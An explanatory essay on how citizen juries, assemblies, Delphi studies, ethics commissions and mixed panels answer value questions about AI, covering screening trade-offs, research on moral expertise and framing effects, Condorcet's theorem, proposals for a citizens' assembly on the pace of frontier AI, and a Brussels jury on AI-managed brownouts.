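# Citizen panels and expert panels for ethical questions about AI: how they work, where they fail, and what standing their answers have

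## Value questions about AI and the panels used to answer them

A value question asks what matters more or what is acceptable, so it stays open even after people agree on the facts. Decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) raise many such questions, such as how many errors a medical system may make, whether an employer owes an explanation to a candidate rejected by software, and how much risk to the public a developer may run. Governments, companies and research institutes sometimes put these questions to a panel instead of answering them alone. A citizen panel is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen partly by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a joint answer. An expert panel consists of people chosen for their knowledge or professional standing. In a mixed panel, citizens and experts are both full members.

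### Where measurement stops

Suppose a health service uses an AI system to screen 10,000 people for a disease, and 100 of them are ill. The service can choose between two settings. Setting A misses 10 of the ill people and raises 500 false alarms, while setting B misses 4 and raises 1,500.

Under setting A, the service calls back 590 people, of whom 90 (about 15%) are ill. Under setting B, it calls back 1,596, of whom 96 (6%) are ill. Moving from A to B therefore finds six more cases but causes 1,000 more false alarms, or roughly 167 for each additional case. These are factual findings from testing and arithmetic, and anyone who doubts them can run a larger trial. Further research can establish how many of the six would have died without early treatment, how many of the 1,000 would undergo a biopsy, and what the follow-up would cost. Once the service knows all that, it still has to decide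 whether finding six more cases is worth 1,000 more false alarms.

Choosing the setting with fewer total errors, which is A with 510 against 1,504, still requires a value judgment. It treats a missed illness as no worse than a false alarm, which is an odd view. If a missed case is *w* times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is 10*w* + 500 under setting A and 4*w* + 1,500 under setting B, so B does less harm whenever *w* exceeds about 167. That threshold comes from the trial. Facts about the disease and its treatment inform *w* but do not determine it. The formula also leaves out who bears the errors. If all four people whom setting B misses belonged to one ethnic minority, many people would want to reconsider the choice, whatever the totals.

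The line between facts and values is not always sharp. Doctors call it overdiagnosis when screening detects a cancer that would never have made the patient ill. Whether a system that finds such a cancer has succeeded or erred depends on what the screening is for, so the system's test results can already include a value judgment.

Figures from real programmes are much like the invented ones. Of every 10,000 women who attend breast screening in Australia, about 500 return for further tests, and about 60 of those have cancer. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, surveyed 802 people eligible for that programme, and only 16% said they had known this. Respondents chose repeatedly between two imaginary programmes that differed in the role, accuracy and ownership of the AI, among other things. Their answers fell into three patterns: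 40% of the sample cared about accuracy above all, 42% strongly opposed AI, and 18% had concerns about it. Some of the opposition may come from doubts about the facts, such as whether the AI would perform as described, so the split in preferences does not by itself prove that respondents hold different values.

Stipulating the facts isolates the value question more cleanly. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) did this in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, with two British citizens' juries of 18 people each, which met for five days in 2019. Jurors chose among a system that explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert, one that matched the expert and gave a partial explanation, and one that beat the expert and explained nothing. The organisers picked the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, whether or not real products performed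 that way. Of the 36 jurors, 31 wanted the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes and 33 wanted it for allocating kidneys. Only 9 wanted it for recruitment and 8 for criminal justice, where 15 preferred the fully explained system. Because the same people weighed the trade-off differently for different uses, an answer about hospitals cannot simply be applied to courts.

Questions about the most advanced AI have this structure too. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) list setting acceptable risk thresholds among the "hard normative questions", whose answers they expect to vary with culture, context and priorities. An outside evaluator can report whether a system stays below a threshold, but somebody must first choose the threshold. The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, object that AI companies currently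 make this choice themselves. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they propose a global citizens' assembly to deliberate on how fast the technology should advance.

### What deliberation adds to a survey

A commissioning body is the organisation that pays for a panel, sets its question and receives its answer. It could run a survey instead, which would reach many more people and could put numbers on a trade-off. Pearce and colleagues estimated from their survey that introducing AI against the community's preferences could reduce participation in screening by up to 22%. A panel of thirty people could not support such an estimate.

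One person's opinion rarely changes a public decision, so most people have little reason to study the issue. Political scientists call this rational ignorance. Conventional polls therefore record impressions of headlines rather than considered opinions, according to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, an introduction to a method that combines polling with discussion.

A careful survey can supply some of the missing information, but not all of it. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) explained the benefits and harms of screening to 1,018 people in the UK and asked them to choose between hypothetical programmes. About a quarter traded benefits against harms. Roughly two-thirds focused mainly on the deaths that screening would prevent, and the researchers' model estimated a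 76% to 92% probability that people in this group would choose screening even if it brought harms and no benefit. The median completion time was about 15 minutes in one of the two samples and 23 in the other. Early participants had found the background information overwhelming, so the team moved it into drop-down boxes. It also removed three comprehension questions that were driving people away. These data make it hard to tell whether the two-thirds had considered the harms and dismissed them or had not fully understood them.

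A citizen panel gives people days to consider a question that a survey would have them answer in minutes. Members read briefing material and question expert witnesses, who have no vote. They also have to give reasons to people who disagree. In the screening example, a member who favours setting B might hear from another who spent weeks waiting for the result of a needless biopsy, and might in turn describe a relative whose cancer a doctor found too late. Neither story settles the value of *w*, but hearing both makes it harder to ignore either harm. With a night or a fortnight between sessions, members can also change their minds without losing face. *Moving beyond the Court of Public Opinion*, an account of a citizens' jury on paying for drugs against extremely rare diseases, adds that deliberation leads people to consider the consequences for others as well as for themselves. That suits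 a decision about a whole programme, because members must consider what the service should do for everyone, not only whether they would want to attend.

Opinions do change under these conditions, sometimes by a lot. When Stanford University researchers brought South Koreans together in 2011 to discuss unification, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%, and support for South Korean nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. The direction is not always easy to predict. In Sofia in 2007, agreement that Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods dropped from 43% to 21%, while agreement that Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease rose from 60% to 69%. These figures show only that participants changed their minds, and one would need other evidence to learn whether good arguments, a slanted briefing or group pressure had changed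 them. Stanford nonetheless presents such results as the conclusions the public would reach if it were better informed and more engaged.

### The main forms of panel

DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* notes that what one country calls a citizens' assembly may be called a jury, panel or council in another. It also reproduces a count of 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023. Most of the typical figures for citizen panels in the table below come from *Models of representative deliberative processes*, in which Česnulaitytė analysed 289 cases for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Her data end in 2020 and cover only processes that a public authority commissioned.

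Ned Crosby devised the citizens' jury in the United States in 1971, while writing a doctoral dissertation on social ethics, although *Do consumer voices in health‐care citizens' juries matter?* gives 1974 as the year of its introduction. The original design had 12 to 24 members; later Canadian and Australian versions are larger and spread their meetings over several weekends. The citizens' assembly began in British Columbia, Canada, in 2004, when the province wanted ordinary voters rather than party politicians to design a new electoral system. Citizens' assemblies have a long average duration, but that average is based on only six cases.

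The Danish Board of Technology created the consensus conference in 1987 by adapting an American procedure in which citizens only chose the experts who deliberated. In the Danish version, citizens question the experts and write the conclusions themselves. Perko (2025), in *The Danish Consensus Conference*, stresses that the consensus is not meant to come from a majority vote or a negotiation. James Fishkin conceived the Deliberative Poll in 1988. It measures the opinions of a random sample before and after a weekend of discussion and, unlike the other citizen panels described here, does not ask the group for a joint text.

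The Delphi study is the oldest of these methods. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others developed it in the 1950s and 1960s at RAND, an American research institute. Experts rate statements anonymously and see the group's answers between rounds. In the early experiments they sat in separate cubicles, as a photograph in INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment* shows. A statement counts as agreed when the share of experts who agree reaches a consensus threshold, which the organisers should fix in advance. Most publications set this threshold between 70% and 85%, according to *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research*. *From Opinions to Outcomes*, a 2026 guide for critical care researchers, cites a review in which panels ranged from 3 members to more than 400.

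Appointed ethics commissions took their modern form in 1974, when the United States Congress created an eleven-member commission on research with human subjects. That commission later wrote the Belmont Report. France established a permanent national ethics committee in 1983. In AI, the best-known example is the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group, whose 52 members published ethics guidelines in 2019.

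Mixed panels have no single inventor and no standard design. Dutch organisers developed a closely related format, the G1000, after a Belgian citizens' initiative of the same name in 2011. A quarter of its participants are officials, politicians and employers, who attend more because of their position than their expertise. A 2017 G1000 on energy in the Dutch municipality of Steenwijkerland also included experts.

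| Form | Typical size | Duration | Members | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4 days, often over several weeks | Citizens, by lot | Joint recommendations |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 19 days over about 11 months | Citizens, by lot | Detailed recommendations, often with a minority report |
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4 days over two weeks | Citizens, by lot, who question an expert panel | Consensus document |
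| Deliberative Poll | 226 | 1 to 3 days | Random sample of citizens | Individual opinions before and after discussion |
| Delphi study | 10 to 20 | Usually 2 to 4 rounds, over weeks or months | Experts whom the organisers select | Ratings and a list of agreed statements |
| Appointed ethics commission | About 10 to 50 | A year or more; some are permanent | Appointees, mainly scholars and professionals | Report with recommendations, sometimes with dissents |
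| Mixed panel | No standard; 346 in the G1000 | No standard; about 2 days over four weeks in the G1000 | Citizens with experts or office-holders | Varies; the G1000 adopts proposals by majority vote |

### Three standards for judging a panel

No measurement can show that a panel chose the right value of *w*, so critics and defenders of panels argue mostly about how the panel reached its answer and what entitles it to give one. The quality of its reasoning depends on whether members had accurate and balanced information, took opposing arguments seriously and gave reasons that support their conclusion. The fairness of its representation depends on whether the people the decision affects had a fair chance of a seat, or at least whether some members share their views and experiences. Its authority depends on whether people outside the panel have good reason to accept the result or act on it.

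Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, similarly distinguish reasoning from representation. They ask whether a jury's conclusions are deliberative, meaning that they express the participants' considered views, and whether they are democratic, meaning that they express the views of the wider public. To find out, they combine a survey of participants with transcripts and documents, and they tried this method on a 28-member Australian jury about AI in healthcare. Choosing a panel's size involves a trade-off between the two qualities. A small jury represents the population less well, but researchers can record all of its small-group discussions and examine how members treated one another's arguments. A Deliberative Poll with hundreds of participants is more representative but gives each of them less time to speak.

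Organisers choose the members of Delphi studies and ethics commissions for their knowledge of the subject. That knowledge helps with the factual part of a question, though philosophers dispute whether anyone is an expert on the value part. Because organisers select for knowledge, the panel's agreement is no evidence of what the public thinks. An open consultation may attract far more people than a jury, but Seger and colleagues consider its claim to democratic legitimacy weak because the participants select themselves. By legitimacy they mean acceptance that the process was fair and well considered, which people can grant even when they would have decided otherwise.

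That kind of legitimacy does not oblige anyone to follow a panel's answer. In 2017 the South Korean government convened 471 citizens for a three-day Deliberative Poll to decide whether work on two nuclear reactors should resume. The citizens favoured resuming it, and the government complied. But most panels only advise, and their influence depends on whether the commissioning body has promised to respond. Expert panels more often rely on professional recognition, especially where law or technical standards refer to the state of the art, meaning the practice established and accepted at the time. Even if a citizens' jury reasoned well and represented the public fairly on the choice between settings A and B, the manufacturer of the screening system might have no duty to consider its answer.

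## Deciding whether citizens or experts should answer

A commissioning body might reasonably put a value question to people who study values for a living. The argument for doing so has three premises: some answers to moral questions are better than others, some people are identifiably better at finding them, and everyone else has good reason to defer to those people. Philosophers have disputed all three, and experiments provide evidence on the second.

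### Whether some moral answers are better than others

In the middle of the twentieth century, several leading British philosophers thought their discipline had no moral advice to give. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgments express attitudes and so cannot be true or false, and called it "silly, as well as presumptuous" for a philosopher to pose as the champion of virtue. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have "no special information not available to the general public" about right and wrong. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer attacked this view in a short article, *Moral Experts* (1972). He conceded that there could be no moral experts if everyone's moral views were equally good, but he thought few philosophers still believed they were, even among those who traced moral judgments to emotion.

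The argument for experts requires only that some answers can be worse than others, which can be true even if no moral facts hold independently of what people think. An answer can be worse because it contradicts the person's other beliefs. An official who thinks a missed illness is worse than a false alarm, yet picks the screening system with the fewest total errors, has made a mistake by his own standards. Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, describes much of his work as a search for such conflicts. For example, most people think it seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet they do not condemn someone who declines to save a distant child at a similar cost.

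Singer admits that exposing a conflict leaves people to choose which belief to give up. Someone could restore consistency by accepting that it is permissible to let the child drown. Careful reasoning therefore rules out some answers without selecting one, and two people with consistent views may still disagree about how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed illness. Skill in careful reasoning is enough to support having an expert check other people's reasoning, but it is weaker support for having the expert pick the answer.

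### Whether ethicists judge better

Singer argues that moral expertise comes from work and time, not special wisdom. In his example, a person deciding whether to eat meat needs facts about animal suffering, farming and the food supply. They must then select the relevant facts, combine them with a moral position, and guard against being swayed by their liking for meat. Someone who has ample time and knows moral arguments should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone with neither advantage.

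*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training contributes to it. More of them agreed that philosophers are better at analysing moral problems than agreed that philosophers are better at judging them. Philosophers are hardly neutral on this question, however. In *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise* (Schmittat and Burgmer, 2020), laypeople associated moral experts with a virtuous character and concern for others, and gave education and training less weight than they did for other kinds of expert.

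Researchers can't check how an ethicist weighed the errors against later results, as they can check a radiologist's scan readings against biopsies. They have therefore looked for signs of unreliability. If a judgment changes with the order of the questions or the wording of the options, something irrelevant probably influenced it.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of hypothetical cases in varying order. One pair came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander sacrifices one, either by diverting the trolley onto a side track where it kills one person (the switch case) or by shoving a heavy person into its path (the push case). Among non-academics, 53% rated the two acts as morally equivalent when they saw the switch case first, and 68% when they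 saw the push case first. The figures were 54% and 73% among professional philosophers, and 50% and 75% among philosophers with doctorates who specialised or claimed competence in ethics.

These philosophers may have answered carelessly, or perhaps only specialists in the particular problem count as experts. The same researchers tested both possibilities in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated a switch case and either a push case or a variant in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. The researchers told half the participants to consider opposing arguments and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

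Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease would kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read descriptions of the same programmes that gave the number of people who would die. The results below are for the trolley cases and the first disaster each person read about.

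| Measure | Philosophers | Other academics |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths | 79% | 83% |
| Chose the gamble when the wording was about lives saved | 32% | 43% |

| Rated the two trolley cases as equivalent | Switch case first | Switch case second |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics specialists | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

Telling people to reflect roughly doubled the time they took over the trolley cases but reduced neither the order effects nor the wording effects. Familiarity with the problems, a stable prior opinion and self-declared expertise made no difference to these effects either. The ethics specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, because that comparison included only 99 of them.

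In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested five known biases on ethicists and laypeople, and their results were slightly more favourable to ethicists. The overall effect was smaller among ethicists, but the difference was not statistically significant. One of the five scenarios significantly shifted ethicists' answers, compared with two for laypeople. That difference came from a scenario about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, and Wiegmann acknowledged that this finding would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of tests.

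Singer argued that experts are better at eliminating bias, among other things, but in these experiments they were little or no better at it. The results don't undermine the rest of his argument, because participants spent a minute or two on a short puzzle, while an ethics commission may spend a year on evidence and argument. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves cite earlier research in which philosophy graduate students were substantially better than comparison groups, including schoolteachers, at evaluating arguments and evidence. The psychologist David Mandel has also argued that the wording effect may not be an error, because people may read "200 people will be saved" as meaning at least 200, which would make the certain option a sensible choice. But if that were the explanation, the same pattern should have appeared in the second disaster each person read about, and answers there moved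 towards an even split.

In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, Archard (2011) argues that modern moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know and use. A philosopher may be able to develop it into a fuller set of judgments, but that is a limited kind of expertise. Archard rejects several other familiar arguments against moral expertise, including that philosophers disagree too much and that nobody can identify the experts.

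### Whether the public should defer

Even if ethicists do judge better, whether other people should adopt their answers depends on the kind of deference involved. The philosopher Sarah McGrath distinguishes two kinds in *Sarah McGrath*, a podcast interview by Pierson and Gibert. In impure moral deference, one person relies on another's knowledge of the facts, as when someone accepts a historian's verdict on which war criminal was the worst because the historian knows what each man did. In pure moral deference, both people know the same facts and one adopts the other's moral view. Her example is a husband who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but believes it is immoral because his wife told him so. This seems odd, although it wouldn't seem odd for him to turn left because his wife, who has a better sense of direction, told him to.

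McGrath thinks that moral questions have correct answers, and she sees nothing wrong in principle with pure deference. She thinks the difficulty is identifying the people who deserve it. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a compatible explanation of why moral deference seems odd, which is that deferring seems suspicious when the other person is no better placed to judge than oneself. McGrath compares it to asking a friend what the weather is like while standing at a window together. If this explanation is right, a proven record of better moral judgment would remove the oddity, but no ethicist can produce one.

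Even a proven record would not give an expert the right to decide. In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2008) calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that someone who knows better is entitled to rule. A patient can accept that the surgeon knows more and still refuse the operation. Archard similarly appeals to autonomy and democracy to argue that philosophers should not want others to defer to them.

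Much of what an ethics commission can offer requires only impure deference. Its members may know how a system works, what happened under earlier rules and which arguments have already failed. A government can rely on that knowledge without letting them choose the acceptable level of risk. In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, Reber (2025) distrusts philosophers who pronounce on every subject. He wants political philosophers to work out in advance which democratic principles a citizens' deliberation should respect.

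### A say for those who bear the risk

One argument for asking citizens is that the people harmed by errors should have a say. In an interview published in October 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that nobody elected him to make that choice. She cites polling in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. Her objection would stand even if Altman were right that the benefits outweigh the harms, just as a surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation that would help.

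In *Democratizing AI Governance*, Ter-Minassian (2025) argues that AI now affects so much of health care, insurance and the media that every citizen has a stake in it, including those who never choose to use it. She also presents the opposing case, that scientific truth does not depend on votes and that some decisions cannot wait, as when epidemiological expertise took precedence over public opinion on COVID-19 lockdowns. The lockdown example only partly supports that case. Epidemiologists could estimate how many deaths a lockdown would prevent, but weighing those deaths against lost schooling and income was a question of values, and governments with similar evidence answered it differently.

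The principle that people who bear a risk deserve a say does not establish how much influence each person should have, or why a panel should be the way to provide it. An election or a referendum gives everyone a vote, while a citizens' jury seats only a few dozen people. Defenders of panels therefore also need to show that a group of ordinary people is likely to answer well.

### Whether many judges outperform a few

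The best-known mathematical argument for large groups comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each voter independently finds the correct one with probability *p*. Among 25 voters the majority is right if at least 13 of them are right. The probability of this is

P = Σ C(25, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(25 − *k*), summed from *k* = 13 to *k* = 25,

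where C(25, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. If *p* is 0.6, then P is 0.846. People who are each wrong 40% of the time form a majority that is wrong only about 15% of the time, because their errors tend to cancel out. If *p* is 0.4, the same arithmetic works against them and the majority is right about 15% of the time.

| Chance that each voter is right | 1 voter | 3 voters | 25 voters | 101 voters |
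|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 85% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 15% | 2% |

Under Condorcet's theorem, skill can outweigh numbers. Three experts who are each right 75% of the time reach a correct majority about 84% of the time, slightly less often than 25 citizens who are each right 60% of the time. If each expert is right 80% of the time, their majority is correct about 90% of the time, which is more often than the citizens' majority.

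Real panel members are not independent, since they read the same briefing and talk to one another. Suppose a panel has 25 members and its briefing is sound two times out of three. Each member is right with probability 0.7 when the briefing is sound and 0.4 when it is misleading. Each member is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is now right only about 71% of the time. Enlarging the panel lowers this figure slightly, toward 67%, because a very large panel is right almost exactly when its briefing is sound.

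Voting can also magnify a shared bias. If 25 philosophers like those in the 2015 experiment voted on the disaster programmes, a majority would choose the gamble almost every time when the wording described deaths, but about 3% of the time when it described lives saved. Expert panels have this problem too, because training gives experts common habits of thought.

More fundamentally, a value question may have no correct answer, in which case *p* has no meaning. Two jurors who weigh missed illnesses and false alarms differently may each be accurately reporting what they care about. A vote shows how many people hold each view, which is useful, but it does not bring anyone closer to a truth. Someone who shares McGrath's belief in correct moral answers can still apply the theorem, but has no way to show that *p* exceeds one half. In a society that took slavery for granted, *p* on that question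 may have been far below one half, and a larger assembly would then have been more likely to get the answer wrong. The theorem is better suited to the factual parts of a panel's work, such as whether a manufacturer's trial resembles the conditions in local hospitals.

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page gave an argument that does not depend on voting. In their computer model, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value, and simulated agents search for the highest. Each agent has three step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 11. It tries each step in turn, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when no step helps. In a group, the next agent continues from the point where the last one got stuck. Hong and Page compared groups of the ten agents that did best alone with groups of ten agents drawn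 at random. With step sizes of up to 12, the random groups reached an average value of about 94.5, and the groups of the best agents about 92.6. The best agents used similar steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to the same effect. Hélène Landemore drew on their work in *Democratic Reason* (2013) to argue that including many people can produce wiser decisions than selecting the most able. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson replied that the theorem has little content. It assumes that whenever the search stalls short of the best solution, some available agent can improve on it. It also allows the group of top performers to consist of copies of one agent. A large random group then succeeds almost by definition. Thompson attributed the simulation results to randomness rather than diversity, and objected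 to treating the model's quantities as human traits.

*Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (Singer 2019) defended the original explanation of the simulations. But *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer, Bramson and colleagues 2019) found that the result depends heavily on the kind of problem. When neighbouring points have unrelated values, doing well on one problem helps an agent little with another. On smoother landscapes, skill carries over, and groups of the best agents can outperform other groups. Most technical work on AI presumably has this kind of regularity, since people can become good at it.

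For value questions, the more serious limitation is that Hong and Page's agents all agree about which solutions are better. The model suits a search for improvements that everyone would welcome, such as a screening system that misses fewer cases without raising more false alarms. People who face a value question disagree about what counts as better. Diversity can still help them, whether or not the theorem applies, because people with different lives notice different harms. For example, a panel with no shift workers may never ask whether patients can attend a second appointment.

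### Why the public should trust a small panel

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that when a citizens' jury reaches a conclusion most of the public rejects, the public has no more reason to defer to the jury than to experts, even if the jury reasoned well. Defenders of juries answer that the jurors are ordinary people, but after days of studying the issue, their opinions are no longer those of ordinary people. Juries are held to produce such informed opinions. A person outside the room cannot tell whether she would have joined the jury's majority or its minority. If she accepts the conclusion merely because the jurors know more than she does, she has at least as much reason to accept the judgment of experts, who know more still. Lafont welcomes panels that inform or challenge public debate, but she objects to letting them decide in the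 public's place.

One reply is that a panel gives outsiders some evidence of what they would have thought if they had taken part. In the 2011 South Korean poll, support for continuing aid to the North rose by 35 percentage points. Before the poll, 57% of participants had not supported it, so at least three in five of them must have changed their minds. A similar person who stayed at home could infer that she would probably have changed hers too, if the sample was representative and the briefing fair. But she would not know which arguments persuaded the others, and Lafont thinks citizens owe one another reasons they can examine.

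In *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, Mark Warren and John Gastil (2015) point out that people cannot study every issue and must trust somebody. They think a citizen panel can deserve that trust because its members have no office to win and no client to serve. Experts often have a professional or financial interest in the outcome, so this reason for trust does not automatically extend to them. Such trust works best when voters use the panel's conclusions as advice before a referendum. Voters then still make the decision themselves, which greatly weakens Lafont's objection.

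*AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on small groups chosen by lot and too little on the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour. A panel meets for a few days and disperses, while parties, unions and campaign groups can keep pressing a government for years.

### A citizens' assembly for the pace of frontier AI

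Landemore has nonetheless proposed a citizens' assembly for one of the largest decisions about AI. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) had already made a general case for governing AI through citizens chosen by lot, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower improvement of AI models and promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman agreed within hours. In an essay published that month, Landemore and Audrey Tang argue that the AI race will continue anyway, because each laboratory fears losing ground to its rivals, and the United States and China fear losing ground to each other.

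They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. Suppose, for illustration, that going slowly is worth 3 to each side if both do it and 0 to a side that does it alone, while racing is worth 2 whatever the other side does. A side that expects its rival to go slowly with probability *q* can expect 3*q* from going slowly too, so it should do so only if *q* is above two-thirds. Neither side has to be forced to slow down if each is confident enough that the other will.

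Inspections can provide some of that confidence. But Landemore and Tang argue that if the laboratories hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, the findings will not reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. They want a witness whom all parties find credible, and propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

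Landemore and Tang's case depends on the payoffs. If racing against a slower rival were worth 4 instead of 2, each side would do better by racing, whatever it expected the other to do, and assurance alone would not help. They think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, but a government that expects a lasting military advantage may not agree. The assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable, but it would rely on technical evaluators to learn whether a laboratory had stayed within the limit.

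Citizens' assemblies are also slow, having lasted about 11 months on average. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes the ideal as in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly and combined with local referenda, but concedes that there may not be time for it. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* suggests that the heads of AI companies are now best placed to organise a global deliberation, because their models can put the same question to hundreds of millions of people in a week. This would be much faster, but it would put the companies in charge of a process that Landemore and Tang value for its independence from AI companies.

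The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2023), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the general demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that most such decisions do not need democratic legitimation, that new forums duplicate the work of existing institutions, and that participation takes time and money in ways that can create new injustices. He also thinks a focus on AI makes people overlook other moral concerns. For instance, a panel on AI in screening may never ask whether the health service would do more good by spending the money on nurses. He doubts that participation is the right remedy for the injustices that motivate the demand for it, and would rather improve the democratic quality of the public agencies that already make and carry out policy.

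These objections are strongest where a capable regulator exists and the decision is routine. They are weaker for frontier AI, where a private company may expose people to serious danger without their consent and, according to Austin, nobody in the US federal government is willing to stop it. The cost objection applies less to a panel of a hundred paid members than to schemes that ask everyone to take part. Himmelreich's point about overlooked alternatives is harder to answer, because a body that considers only AI will tend to miss them.

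### Sorting the tasks

None of these arguments supports using one kind of panel for every decision about AI. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) divides the decisions by task. Citizens are well suited to setting values, such as how much risk a society will bear and for what purpose. Setting values is slow, but it can usually begin before anything has gone wrong. Citizens are also suited to reviewing afterwards whether an institution acted within accepted norms.

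Experts should diagnose technical failures, because this requires specialised knowledge, often within hours, and sharing the details with a large group might help someone exploit the fault. It is harder to decide who should choose an emergency response, because the choice involves values but cannot wait for an assembly. Xiyue proposes that citizens help set the limits in advance, so that officials can act quickly within them.

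A commissioning body can sort its questions by asking whether each concerns values or facts, and how long the answer can wait. Citizens should answer questions about values when there is time, and experts should answer questions that a test or an investigation could settle. Many decisions contain both kinds of question, so the commissioning body has to separate them or choose one of the arrangements that divide the work between citizens and experts.

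Suppose a hospital's AI system starts missing strokes. Engineers and doctors have to find out why. The hospital cannot wait for a citizens' jury before deciding whether to switch the system off, but a jury could have decided a year earlier how many extra missed strokes would require a shutdown and how soon the hospital must tell patients. Once the engineers have reported, a jury can judge whether the hospital kept to those limits.

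## Setting the question and committing to a response

A commissioning body has the most influence over a panel when it sets the question and when it decides what to do with the answer. It can leave the steps in between to a lottery (sortition), independent facilitators and the panel members. But a health service that chose its jurors fairly and briefed them well could still steer them by asking how to introduce an AI screening system instead of whether to introduce one. It could also ask an open question and then ignore the report. Bodies that commission expert panels have the same two powers.

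### How a question shapes the answer

In the screening example, an organiser could write that setting B finds 96% of cases while setting A finds 90%, or that 94% of the people the service calls back under B are healthy, compared with 85% under A. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first makes B look like an obvious improvement and the second makes it look wasteful. Professional training offers little protection against this effect of wording, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments with philosophers showed. A briefing that gives both descriptions, in numbers of people, reduces the influence of the organiser's wording.

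General questions tend to hide disagreement. Nearly everyone agrees that a screening system should find disease and not cause needless worry, but those principles do not help a hospital choose between A and B. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) makes the same point about the rules OpenAI writes for its own AI models. "Be honest" is a good value, but it does not settle what a model should do when honesty conflicts with warmth. OpenAI wants its rules to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language", which is good advice for a panel's question too.

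Organisers can avoid the problem by asking about specific measures. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado met in October 2025 to discuss proposals from Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers. A legislator can use answers to such questions directly, but members have less room to raise problems that the proposals do not address.

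A commissioning body can also leave an option out. A question that begins "How should we use AI to ..." excludes the option of not using it. This can be reasonable, for instance when a parliament has already decided to use AI and the panel's sponsor cannot reopen the decision. But if a panel could not reject a technology, its recommendations do not amount to approval of it.

### The Brussels jury on sharing electricity

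A research project in Brussels held a citizens' jury on letting AI decide who gets less electricity during a brownout, when supply falls short of demand. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), who helped design the jury and observed it, give an unusually frank account of it in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*. The AI system was imaginary, with no data, algorithm or plan to use it.

The organisers recruited 100 volunteers through online and street campaigns, then selected 20 by an adjusted lottery. The jury met for three eight-hour weekend sessions, and members were paid. Of the 20 selected, 14 came to the first session, 12 to the second and 9 to the third.

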